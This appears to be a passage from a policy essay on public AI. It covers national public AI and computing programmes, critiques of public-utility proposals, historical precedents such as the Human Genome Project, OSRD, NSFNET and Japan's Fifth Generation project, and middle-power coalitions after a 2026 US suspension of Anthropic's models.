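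South Korea has the most ambitious plan. It intends to give all 52 million residents a free, unlimited chatbot and an agent that helps them with public services, according to PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* (2026). Groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will run the services. The government is lending them up to 512 advanced Nvidia chips in 2026 and plans to pay the operating costs from 2027, Han (2026) reported in *Can AI be a public utility?* The full launch was due in December 2026.

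If a tenth of the residents asked ten questions a day, each of those chips would have to answer about 1.2 questions a second on average. The chips could probably handle that for short answers from a modest model, but not for agents that work for hours, so the companies will need their own chips or the government will have to buy more. The agent for public services is the more interesting half of the plan, because companies already give away basic chatbots but can't connect them to government services without the government's permission.

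### Public computing in Europe and the United States

The European Union has focused mostly on computing. Its AI Factories are public supercomputers for start-ups and researchers, and in 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several much larger "gigafactories". Epoch AI estimates that a single one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, which is more than the whole fund.

European countries have also divided their computing among separate projects. Tan and colleagues list separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, and say this division left no project with enough computing for a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has over 10 million chip-hours on four European supercomputers, about as much as the Swiss centre devoted to Apertus and related research. Tan and colleagues, one of whom has funding from the project,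 call its models "still unremarkable".

In 2023, a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide that money, and the pilot that began in 2024 relied partly on donations from companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. A smaller American project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, lets researchers examine and alter the inner workings of open-weight models without owning the hardware to run them. Companies that sell closed models have little reason to offer such access, so it is a good example of something public money can provide cheaply when companies do not.

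Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Even if it met that goal, it would have about $500 million a year, or 1% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. That could pay for many datasets like the millet photographs, but not for a frontier model. Donors can also take years to pay what they promise at a summit.

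### Lockwood's objections

In 2024 Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, proposed a much larger programme in which the US government would own and operate data centres, cloud services, datasets and models, and regulate the private AI industry like a public utility. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) goes through their proposal almost line by line. Lockwood had worked on government supercomputers before moving to the AI infrastructure business, so he knew both the public and private sectors but had an interest in the private one.

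Lockwood first disputes Sitaraman and Pascal's hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", saying that no such people exist in AI. To pay competitively, a government would have to pay some engineers more than the president, who earns $400,000 a year. Apertus partly counters this objection, since university researchers did build a working model. But it was about two years behind, roughly as Lockwood would have predicted.

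He also argues that the proposal would spend money on the wrong things. Improving veterans' benefits and researching disease are applications of AI, but most of the cost is in the data centres and models they run on. Duplicating these to build the applications would be very wasteful. This is a strong objection to a complete national system, but it hardly applies to the more modest plan of Sieker and colleagues, who also reject competing with commercial infrastructure.

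Lockwood goes too far when he adds that companies will address hunger and disease anyway because hunger among their customers reduces profits. A company that paid to reduce hunger would share the gain with every other company, so each has little reason to pay.

Another problem is that Congress sometimes fails to pass a budget. The shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days. If a public data centre with 10,000 chips had stood idle throughout, it would have wasted about $26 million of computing, at $2.50 per chip per hour. Contractors can reduce the disruption. Lockwood's employer, for example, kept paying him during an earlier shutdown.

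Lockwood's alternative is the arrangement American science agencies already use, in which the government pays for supercomputers and decides what they are for, while companies supply much of the technology and labour. This would pass Sieker and colleagues' test of public control, which doesn't require the state to build anything itself, so the two sides are closer than Lockwood's tone suggests.

### Dependence on the same companies

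Every project described here uses commercial chips, so some of the public money goes to the industry it is meant to counterbalance. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) accepts that Europe can't make everything itself, and aims instead for services that keep running when a supplier withdraws. By that measure, renting a cloud service is riskier than buying chips, because a cloud company can end its service at short notice. Chips a hospital already owns will go on working even if the maker refuses to sell it the next generation.

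The EU's Apply AI strategy plans to spend more than €1 billion to get industries and public bodies to use AI. It doesn't require the results to be open or under public control, so Tarkowski and Sieker warn that it could work mainly as a subsidy for private firms. Europeans already spend €264 billion a year on cloud services and software, 83% of which goes to American providers. If public bodies account for a twentieth of the total, they spend about 13 times the strategy's budget each year, and changing what they buy could matter more than a new fund.

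The usual remedy is to attach conditions to public computing. For example, a government might offer start-ups €2 million of chip time if they publish their models. A company that expects to earn €5 million from keeping its model secret would refuse and rent chips elsewhere, but one that expects to earn only €1 million from secrecy would accept. The condition therefore directs the money towards work that would gain little from being closed, which is where public money should go. Without it, both companies would take the chips and the public would get nothing to build on.

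### Political control

The benefits of public control depend on the public body that exercises it. A government that runs the assistant its citizens use every day could pressure the operators to make it favour the government before an election, or ask to see what people have typed. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they propose strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Lockwood fairly asks why only public AI should have such rules, but that is not a reason for public AI to go without them.

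IELP Blog's *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) questions whether a few government experts who make technical decisions without much transparency are any more democratic than a company under detailed regulation. Tan and colleagues reply that regulation can prevent harm but does little to get a missing product built. They are right about steering, since no safety rule would produce the millet tool, but regulation is the more direct way to control powerful models that companies are already building.

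A public AI service's exposure to political influence also depends on who runs and funds it. South Korea plans to have three rival groups run its service, so a minister who wanted to influence the answers would need several companies to cooperate. The Inference Utility depends on foundations and donors, which protects it from ministers but gives voters no say. Publishing models openly helps in either case, because outsiders can test them for political bias and run an earlier version if a new one is biased.

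### Does a public option have to match the frontier?

Supporters often present public AI as a counterbalance to AI companies. Schneier does so in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, and says the aim is not to replace them. One way public AI can counterbalance companies is by limiting what they can charge. Suppose a public model costs its users 10. The most a buyer will pay for a company's model is 10 plus the difference between what that model and the public one are worth to the buyer. If the public model is useless for the buyer's task, it doesn't limit the price.

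| Task | Value with the frontier model | Value with the public model | Most the company can charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating a residence permit | 50 | 48 | 12 |
| Answering residents' questions | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Writing a large program unaided | 500 | 0 | 500 |

A public model that lags well behind commercial ones can still hold down prices for translation, but not for the hardest work, which is becoming a bigger part of what AI can do. If the length of the tasks that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a model two years behind will manage tasks only about a hundredth as long.

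Commercial open-weight models already have this effect on prices, and the best of them is only about three months behind the frontier. As long as companies keep releasing such models, a public body can get most of the benefit by running them for people who need them, without training its own. Training its own model is mainly insurance in case the releases stop. Even a mediocre model has some value as insurance, because a team that has built one can build another much faster than a government starting from nothing.

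Sitaraman and Pascal also expected contractors to charge the government less if it could do the work itself. Lockwood doubts this, because AI companies short of staff and chips can sell to someone else. He is probably right about frontier models. For simpler systems, officials who can run an open model themselves will at least know when a quoted price is too high.

Utility-style rules do not depend on how good the public model is. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) separates a regulator's choice of which layers of the industry to regulate from its choice of legal tools for each. A non-discrimination rule, for example, could require a cloud company to offer rival AI developers the same terms it gives its own.

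Lockwood objects that an AI company can move to a country with looser rules, unlike a water company, which has to stay where its customers are. A government can reduce that risk by applying its rules to any company that sells to its residents, wherever it is based. This works for a large market such as the United States or the EU, but a company might leave a small one rather than comply.

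## What public institutions achieved in other technologies

Public AI programmes are still small, but governments have run large programmes in other technologies, and economists have measured the effects of some. The Human Genome Project, American research during the Second World War and the academic network NSFNET each changed the course of a technology, while Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, itself an AI programme, largely did not.

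### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990. It aimed to sequence the human genome, which means working out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Its American planners expected this to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. Laboratories in six countries took part, but according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so they could largely set the rules for everyone else.

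The Human Genome Project's most important rule came from a February 1996 meeting in Bermuda, where its leaders agreed that laboratories should put new sequences online within a day. American policy had previously allowed six months. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who proposed the change, had already tried daily sharing in their work on a worm, where it helped laboratories catch errors and avoid duplicating each other's work. The rule also made it harder for anyone to patent genes. Participants also agreed not to seek patents or keep the first use of the data for themselves, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*. One delegate worried about "sloppy stuff" getting into the databases, and Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their data policies to stay in the project.

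In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome in three years with a faster, cheaper method. He planned to release data every three months and sell access to a database. When the public project's leaders objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts. The public project asked for more money, moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 and made a rough draft its first priority. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project finished in April 2003.

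In the meantime, some genes were available only from Celera. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. These customers paid because they didn't want to wait for the public project, which they knew would release the same genes by 2003.

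### What Celera's restrictions cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) used this episode to measure how restrictions on data affect later research. Of the 27,882 genes in her data, Celera held 1,682 for a year or two. She compared these with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft.

| Outcome by 2009 | Genes Celera held | Public genes from 2001 |
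| --- | --- | --- |
| Average publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The table exaggerates the harm because Celera's genes were less promising on average. The public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33, and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

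Her other two tests avoid most of this problem. In one, she followed the same genes over time and found that a gene attracted about 0.11 more publications a year once Celera's restrictions ended; the average for all genes was 0.24. In the other, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 it released in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes were released first, so the two groups should have been equally promising. New papers soon appeared at similar rates for both, but knowledge of what the genes do stayed about a year behind for the group that Celera had held a year longer. Williams puts the overall loss at 20–30% of later research and product development.

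Celera's confusing terms may be part of the explanation. One academic told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Celera's restrictions lasted a combined 2,317 gene-years, counting one year for each gene released in 2002 and two for each released in 2003. If each of those years delayed research on one gene by a year, and all genes were equally valuable, an average speed-up of one month across the genome would have offset the delay. Celera's entry may well have produced that speed-up, since many observers credit it with the public project's faster schedule. Williams also points out that some researchers may have switched to other genes. Her results mainly suggest that, once Celera existed, it would have been better to pay the company a lump sum and release its data.

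Private ownership may not always hold research back. Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* and found that, on average, the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later innovation. Celera's contracts restricted people from sharing the data itself, which may have done more harm than a patent would have.

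The public project's largest effect was to limit how long Celera's restrictions lasted. This effect is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe how long the restrictions would have lasted without the project.

### American research in the Second World War

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. The resulting organisation, called the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) from 1941, had spent $536 million by 1946 (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) puts this at ten to a hundred times what the US government had previously invested in research.

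OSRD contracted out most of its research, signing over 2,500 contracts with universities and companies. It let many of them start work before the paperwork was complete. Army and Navy officers helped choose the projects, and liaison officers followed them from the laboratory to mass production. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone grew to more than 4,000 people.

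The malaria programme shows how much these military users mattered, because the military's ability to get soldiers to take an existing drug achieved more than the invention of a new one. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a German drug that had been on sale for years but that they had avoided because of its side effects. After researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur in effect ordered its use, and malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

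Even in wartime, several companies refused to sign contracts that left all decisions about patents to the government. OSRD eventually gave most industrial contractors the first right to patent their inventions, in return for a free licence to use them for national defence. It kept stronger rights where it had paid for most of a new laboratory, as it had for the radar laboratory at MIT.

*America, Jump-Started*, a later study by the same two economists, examined the long-term effects using data on every invention that OSRD funded. Wartime research created clusters of technology companies across the country, and these areas had more high-tech start-ups and jobs until at least the 1970s. It also permanently shifted American invention towards the fields OSRD had funded. Ten states received about 90% of the money, and the two largest programmes, radar and rockets, went mostly to MIT and the California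 Institute of Technology. So the gains probably went largely to places that already had strong laboratories.

This pattern is also the main reason for caution about the study. OSRD chose contractors who could start quickly, often in places that might have prospered anyway. Many of them kept receiving military contracts during the Cold War, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the wartime money. I would be surprised if the true effect were zero, but some of the measured growth may have other causes.

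Not everyone involved wanted the new direction. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (2011) argues that the methods Bush used to mobilise scientists so quickly also led to the later failure of civilian oversight, which disappointed him.

### NSFNET and the handover of the internet

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) built NSFNET in the mid-1980s to connect researchers to supercomputers. The first version linked six centres at 56 kilobits a second, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 1986). By mid-1987 it was overloaded. Merit, a Michigan university network, recalls that people's research was already "critically dependent" on it. Merit took over its operation with IBM and the telephone company MCI, and together they made the links almost 28 times as fast. The programme cost the NSF about $200 million between 1986 and 1995.

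In December 1985 Dennis Jennings, who led the programme, chose TCP/IP as its standard, according to *About NSF.net*. TCP/IP is a set of rules for dividing data into packets and delivering them, and any manufacturer could use it without permission. According to Merit, other federal networks used a mixture of standards, including two owned by computer makers, DEC's DECnet and IBM's SNA. A university that wanted a subsidised connection to NSFNET had to support TCP/IP, whichever company had sold it its computers.

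The NSF's acceptable use policy also limited commercial traffic on NSFNET, so companies that wanted to serve business customers had to build their own networks. In 1991 they set up an exchange to pass traffic directly between those networks, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*. Living Internet's *NSFNET* reports that the NSF began the same year to let companies' research departments use NSFNET for open scholarly work. The policy let the government pay for researchers' connections without giving businesses a free service that would have undercut the new private networks.

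By 1995 private networks could carry the internet's backbone traffic, and the NSF shut its own backbone down. It designated four access points as a replacement, where private networks could exchange traffic, according to Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*. But the NSF did not require the networks to connect to each other on fair terms, and the Internet Society article traces the continued lack of regulation partly to this decision.

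A public internet backbone removes much of the power that large networks have over small ones. Suppose one network has 50 million customers and another has one million. If they disconnect, the small network's customers lose contact with 50 million people, while the large network's customers lose contact with only one million. Disconnection would hurt the small network more, so the large one can demand payment for staying connected. Kesan and Shah (2001), in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, criticised the lack of competition after the government privatised the backbone and the domain name system, and proposed measures to promote competition.

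The evidence that NSFNET caused the internet's success is weaker than the evidence on genes, because there is no comparable group of networks that went without it. TCP/IP already ran on the ARPANET and might have spread anyway, but NSFNET gave the protocol many users early. By late 1992, NSFNET connected more than 7,500 networks, a third of them outside the United States.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

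In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. It would use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer deduces the answers. For example, from the facts that Keiko is Ren's mother and Ren is Mai's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer would deduce that Keiko is Mai's grandmother. Many processors would make such deductions at the same time. The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

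Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project went fairly well as research. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its enormous gains from running processors in parallel. Bibel specialized in automated deduction, so he was probably a sympathetic judge. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the planning the project's most valuable part, because Japan's leading experts collected information from around the world, agreed on a view of the future and shared it with industry.

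The agreed view was wrong about what people would buy. Ordinary workstations and personal computers sold in far larger numbers, improved quickly and ran the software that customers already had. If a specialised machine starts out 20 times as fast as an ordinary one at its task, and ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months, the advantage disappears in about six and a half years, well before the end of a ten-year project.

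Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world, and that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal. This is only partly convincing, since the project's early aims included systems for the major computer applications of the following decade. The project did leave Japan with more computer scientists. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) reported that it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

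The failure is weak evidence against public research in general, because private investors made a similar mistake. In the 1980s several American companies sold computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language for AI, and they too lost most of their market to ordinary workstations. The failure is better evidence against committing to one design for ten years when the alternatives are improving fast.

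### Four points of comparison

The four cases differ in whether the institution had a defined product, whether it had committed users, whether its results were open, and whether it led the field or was trying to catch up with a private rival.

| Case | Defined product | Committed users | Open results | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Genome Project | A complete sequence | Geneticists | Within a day | Set the pace until 1998, then raced Celera |
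| OSRD | Many, each for a military need | The armed forces | Often secret, with mixed patent rights | Raced enemy countries, not a company |
| NSFNET | A working network | Researchers | Open standard, restricted traffic | Ahead of private networks at first |
| Fifth Generation | A new kind of computer, loosely defined | Few outside the project | Mostly published | Tried to lead, but the market overtook it |

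The clearest difference between the successes and the failure is that the successes had committed users. Openness does not distinguish them, because OSRD succeeded while keeping much of its work secret, and the Fifth Generation project published much of its work but still had few users. Openness did affect how widely others could build on the results, as the research on Celera's genes shows.

The Human Genome Project also shows that a public body can fall behind a private rival and still succeed. Its researchers had an advantage over the Japanese engineers because the human genome did not change during the project, so each gene they sequenced left one fewer to do, regardless of what Celera had already finished.

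Four cases can't establish a general rule, particularly since three of them are famous because they succeeded. A fair test would also include the many forgotten public programmes.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

Frontier models, like the market the Fifth Generation project aimed at, keep changing while a public project is under way, but they change much faster. At the rate AI prices have been falling, a public project that began with a 20-fold cost advantage would lose it in about 14 months. Celera could no longer charge for a gene once the public project had released it, but an AI company can release a better model before a public model matches its previous one.

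Datasets are more like the genome, because a public body can finish them and they stay useful. American scientists set up the Protein Data Bank, for example, in the 1970s. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite it as an early case of researchers sharing results before publication. Decades later, Google DeepMind used the bank's protein structures to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape. Public money had made an important scientific problem much easier for a private laboratory to work on, and nobody had to pay the laboratory to choose it.

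The lesson about users is easier to apply. A public health service could agree to use an AI assistant for nurses before anyone builds it, specify what it must do and provide staff to test it. Apertus, the Swiss public model, instead had to find most of its users after its release. But a health service has less authority over its nurses than an army has over its soldiers, so it would need a tool that nurses want.

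Daily release would also suit public AI datasets that contain no private information, but it suits powerful models less well. A DNA sequence does little harm by itself, but a capable model can help criminals, and its developers cannot recall the weights after publishing them. The confusion over Celera's terms suggests that anything a public body releases should come with a short, standard licence.

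The analogy is weakest on money and staff. OSRD's entire wartime spending, in 2022 dollars, was less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. By October 1941 its research involved 78% of America's top physicists, many of whom had friends or relatives who might have to fight. A government recruiting from AI companies today cannot rely on a war to motivate people to leave. For most AI, private companies rather than the government are the main customers and have to put the results to use, and Gross and Sampat warn that OSRD is a poorer guide in such cases.

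NSFNET began before there was a commercial internet industry, so governments can no longer copy it in full for AI. They can still learn from how it ended. The NSF had the most power to demand fair terms while private networks depended on its backbone, and it gave up that power when it shut the backbone down. AI companies now want public data, land and grid connections. A government could supply these on the condition that smaller developers get fair access, but it would have to set that condition before the companies have what they need.

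## Coalitions of countries that build or bargain together

A government can set conditions for AI companies that want its land or electricity, but most governments deal with these companies mainly as customers. In June 2026 they learned that being a customer gives them little protection.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order the company received from the US government three days later. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

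The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover and potentially exploit software flaws, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic objected that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations that the government had approved.

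The cut-off changed the debate among middle powers, which are countries with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. They had worried that an American supplier might raise its prices or change its terms, but in this case the US government stopped a supplier that wanted to keep selling. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay written that weekend, says the administration was acting on a domestic worry about cybersecurity and had not seriously considered the effect on allies. If so, neither a good contract with Anthropic nor good relations with Washington would have helped.

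Earlier that month, before the cut-off, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Its prime minister, Mark Carney, then cited the cut-off as a reason to "build out and diversify". Britain and the European Union each lobbied for exemptions to get their own access back, and European officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with the Americans, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration kept allies away from the most powerful models even after the controls ended.

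The immediate damage was probably small, because customers could return to an older model or switch to a competitor's or an open-weight one. Middle powers have more reason to fear a longer cut-off, or one that comes when hospitals and power companies rely on a model with no close substitute.

### A joint company or a joint laboratory

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that middle powers already spend public money on AI, but do so separately.

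A country might put $30 million into a model or $500 million into a data centre, which is too little to compete, and the resulting models mostly go unused. Tan and colleagues propose a Public AI Company that would combine these efforts. Each country would nominate one organisation, such as the start-up Mistral in France or the national supercomputing centre in Spain. The organisations would train models together, share computing and sell through a single interface. Each would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft that Airbus builds.

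The company would start with about four laboratories and would not train a frontier model at first. Tan and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at $2 billion in 2025, and thought the world already had enough good open models. The company would instead find users for those models and learn from the users' feedback. Finding users may be the hardest part, since in July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France.

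Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, designed such an institution to develop trustworthy AI. A separate proposal put the cost of a European laboratory at about €35 billion ($41 billion). Epoch AI estimates that this would pay for one large data centre and little else. Under Oxford's November 2025 blueprint for multinational AI development, several countries would also pool their resources.

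Whether a coalition should model itself on CERN or Airbus depends largely on whether it wants to produce research or products. Tan and colleagues think research consortia have the wrong incentives to make something people will use, because their members divide a fixed sum among as many as 20 research agendas. That is a good reason to prefer a company if the aim is to replace ChatGPT in government offices, but a much weaker one if the aim is to study how to make AI reliable, since a company would have to find customers for that research.

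### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks these plans are too small for a world in which the United States restricts its best models. He reasons that if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and America is an unreliable supplier, a country that wants independence needs its own frontier model. He proposes that the EU, Canada and Australia build one together, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join later. Governments would pay for most of the project and own it, but a small group of founders would run it like an American AI company.

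His estimates for four years add up to roughly $500 billion:

| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing while the data centres go up | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | $3 billion |

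The largest item would buy about three million advanced Nvidia chips, which need 5–6 gigawatts of power. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the same capacity would cost $190–228 billion, so Leicht has allowed generously for inexperience and a crowded market. Some of his other figures are rough. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to at most $4.8 billion over four years. The $80 billion would pay for things like cheaper electricity and grants to regions that host data centres, and he calls it "effectively a package of bribes".

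The total may still be too low. Leicht based the amount of computing on what one major American laboratory had scheduled by June, and Anthropic has since disclosed $900 billion in computing commitments, although much of that will serve customers. Leicht also hopes the project will produce a frontier model within two years of launch, but at the rate METR measured, frontier models will be much more capable by then.

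Europe could afford it even if no other country contributed. Spread over four years, the whole cost would be about 0.7% of the EU's annual output. But Leicht does not expect any government to try, and he says some readers will take his essay as proof that the idea is absurd. He describes another danger in *What AI Summits Are For*.

A coalition that turned away from both great powers could lose access to the AI of each if those two proved to be the only centres of power.

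Leicht also rejects the cheaper option of a "fast follower", a company that stays a few months behind the frontier. He says a follower would be no use if the United States withheld its best models, and that importing those models would be cheaper if it didn't. This argument leaves out temporary interruptions like the 19-day one that occurred, during which a model three months behind would have covered most needs. A government can get that protection for far less than $500 billion by keeping an open-weight model running on its own computers.

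### What Europe and Japan are doing

The European Commission compared its planned AI gigafactories to CERN when it announced them in February 2025. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Leicht's budget is about 43 times the public contribution. The public share has shrunk since the announcement, and the first sites should open around mid-2028. A smaller scheme, RAISE, pools resources for using AI in science and began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. Neither scheme makes one organisation responsible for a product.

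Brookings recommends concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American companies are less entrenched than in chatbots. China is strong in robotics, but a hospital or grid operator may refuse to let a Chinese system control its equipment, whatever the price. The coalition could begin with Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots that has attracted 44 investors, including MUFG Bank. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, roughly a hundredth of the number in Leicht's plan. Relying on those chips would still expose Noetra to American export rules.

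Brookings expects such an effort to cost several hundred billion dollars, far more than existing European funds can supply, and wants public purchasing to help fill the gap. Public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods and services. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money for the gigafactories. Most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, so governments could not redirect much of it quickly. But unlike a research grant, a binding order from a railway gives a developer both income and a place to test its product.

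| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Owner | Budget | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus for AI | Compete while serving the public | Ten named countries and others, starting with four laboratories | Governments and companies | $2 billion for one leading model | Services based on open models, then frontier models |
| CERN for AI | Trustworthy AI | European countries and partners | Member governments | About €35 billion | Research and models |
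| The Moonshot | Independence from the United States | The EU, Canada and Australia at first | Governments, later partly private | About $500 billion over four years | A frontier model |
| Brookings' plan | Choice and bargaining power | Europe, Japan and South Korea at first | Undecided | Several hundred billion dollars | AI for industry and public services |

### Bargaining for access

Middle powers could instead use what they already make to secure access to American models. The Dutch company ASML builds the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies essential materials. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, suggested in February 2026 that a country could gain influence by becoming indispensable in one such part of the supply chain. Forethought, a research group, says middle powers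 should insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get, and turn to China if they are refused.

Leicht prefers bargaining to his own $500 billion project in most circumstances. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he writes that shared values have not kept alliances stable, so allies need "hard leverage and mutual dependency". He told Tom Reed in an interview that the best outcome would be a supply chain across the whole alliance, with each country doing what it does well. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball also urge middle powers to compete at putting frontier AI to use in their economies and governments, which depends on those countries having access to it.

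Leicht's building project needs leverage too, because it would have to buy its chips from Nvidia. If the United States blocked the sale, the coalition would withhold chipmaking machines and materials. Leicht expects this to work mainly because Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and has influence in Washington, would press the government to allow the sale.

Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their supplies to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The United States could respond quickly, because its export rules already cover some foreign chipmaking equipment that contains American technology. A threat to cut off supply can also destroy the advantage behind it, because it gives the other side a reason to develop its own. According to Leicht, the Trump administration has hesitated to restrict chip sales to China partly because it fears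 that China would develop its own chips. A country that controls an essential supply therefore benefits most from threatening to withhold it if it never has to do so.

But a threat deters only officials who think about the other side's reaction before they act. The Netherlands and South Korea had their strong positions in June 2026, but the order still cut off their citizens like everyone else. If Leicht is right that Washington hardly considered its allies, unspoken leverage was unlikely to prevent the order. An agreement that set out in advance what would follow a cut-off might have been more effective.

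Leicht made the case for bargaining again in "Alliance Engine". The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European-owned technology, titled her reply "'Middle Power Leverage' is Vassalage with Better Branding". The charge is fair if a country trades its strongest asset for a supply that Washington can still cut off, but less fair if cutting it off would also do the United States serious harm. The June cut-off supports Caffarra's view, although nobody had yet organised the leverage that Leicht has in mind. Caffarra's alternative also takes time, and a country building its own technology has to buy American chips in the meantime.

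### Why members might leave

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. But Britain is the country Leicht expects the United States to tempt away with a separate deal. A hypothetical example shows why such a deal could by itself stop a joint project.

Suppose five countries each promise $100 billion to a laboratory that needs at least $400 billion. If the laboratory succeeds, it will be worth $160 billion to each member, so each gains $60 billion after paying its share.

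1. The United States offers the first country guaranteed access to its models and new data centres, a package worth $80 billion to that country. The country leaves, because $80 billion is more than $60 billion.
2. Four members remain, which is just enough. Each would still gain $60 billion if they all stayed.
3. The United States makes the same offer to a second country, which also leaves. The laboratory now has only $300 billion and cannot succeed.
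4. The other three lose whatever they have already spent. They will now accept a much worse offer, or get none.

The five countries could have gained $300 billion between them, but instead two of them gain $160 billion and the rest gain nothing. Even those two may get less than they expected, since the United States has less reason to be generous once the rival project has ended. Governments that foresee this may never sign up.

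The United States already has a framework for such deals in Pax Silica, an agreement on secure AI supply chains that it leads and 24 parties have signed. The EU joined in late June 2026, weeks after the cut-off began. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. Under the draft, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. It is unclear whether the State Department sent it.

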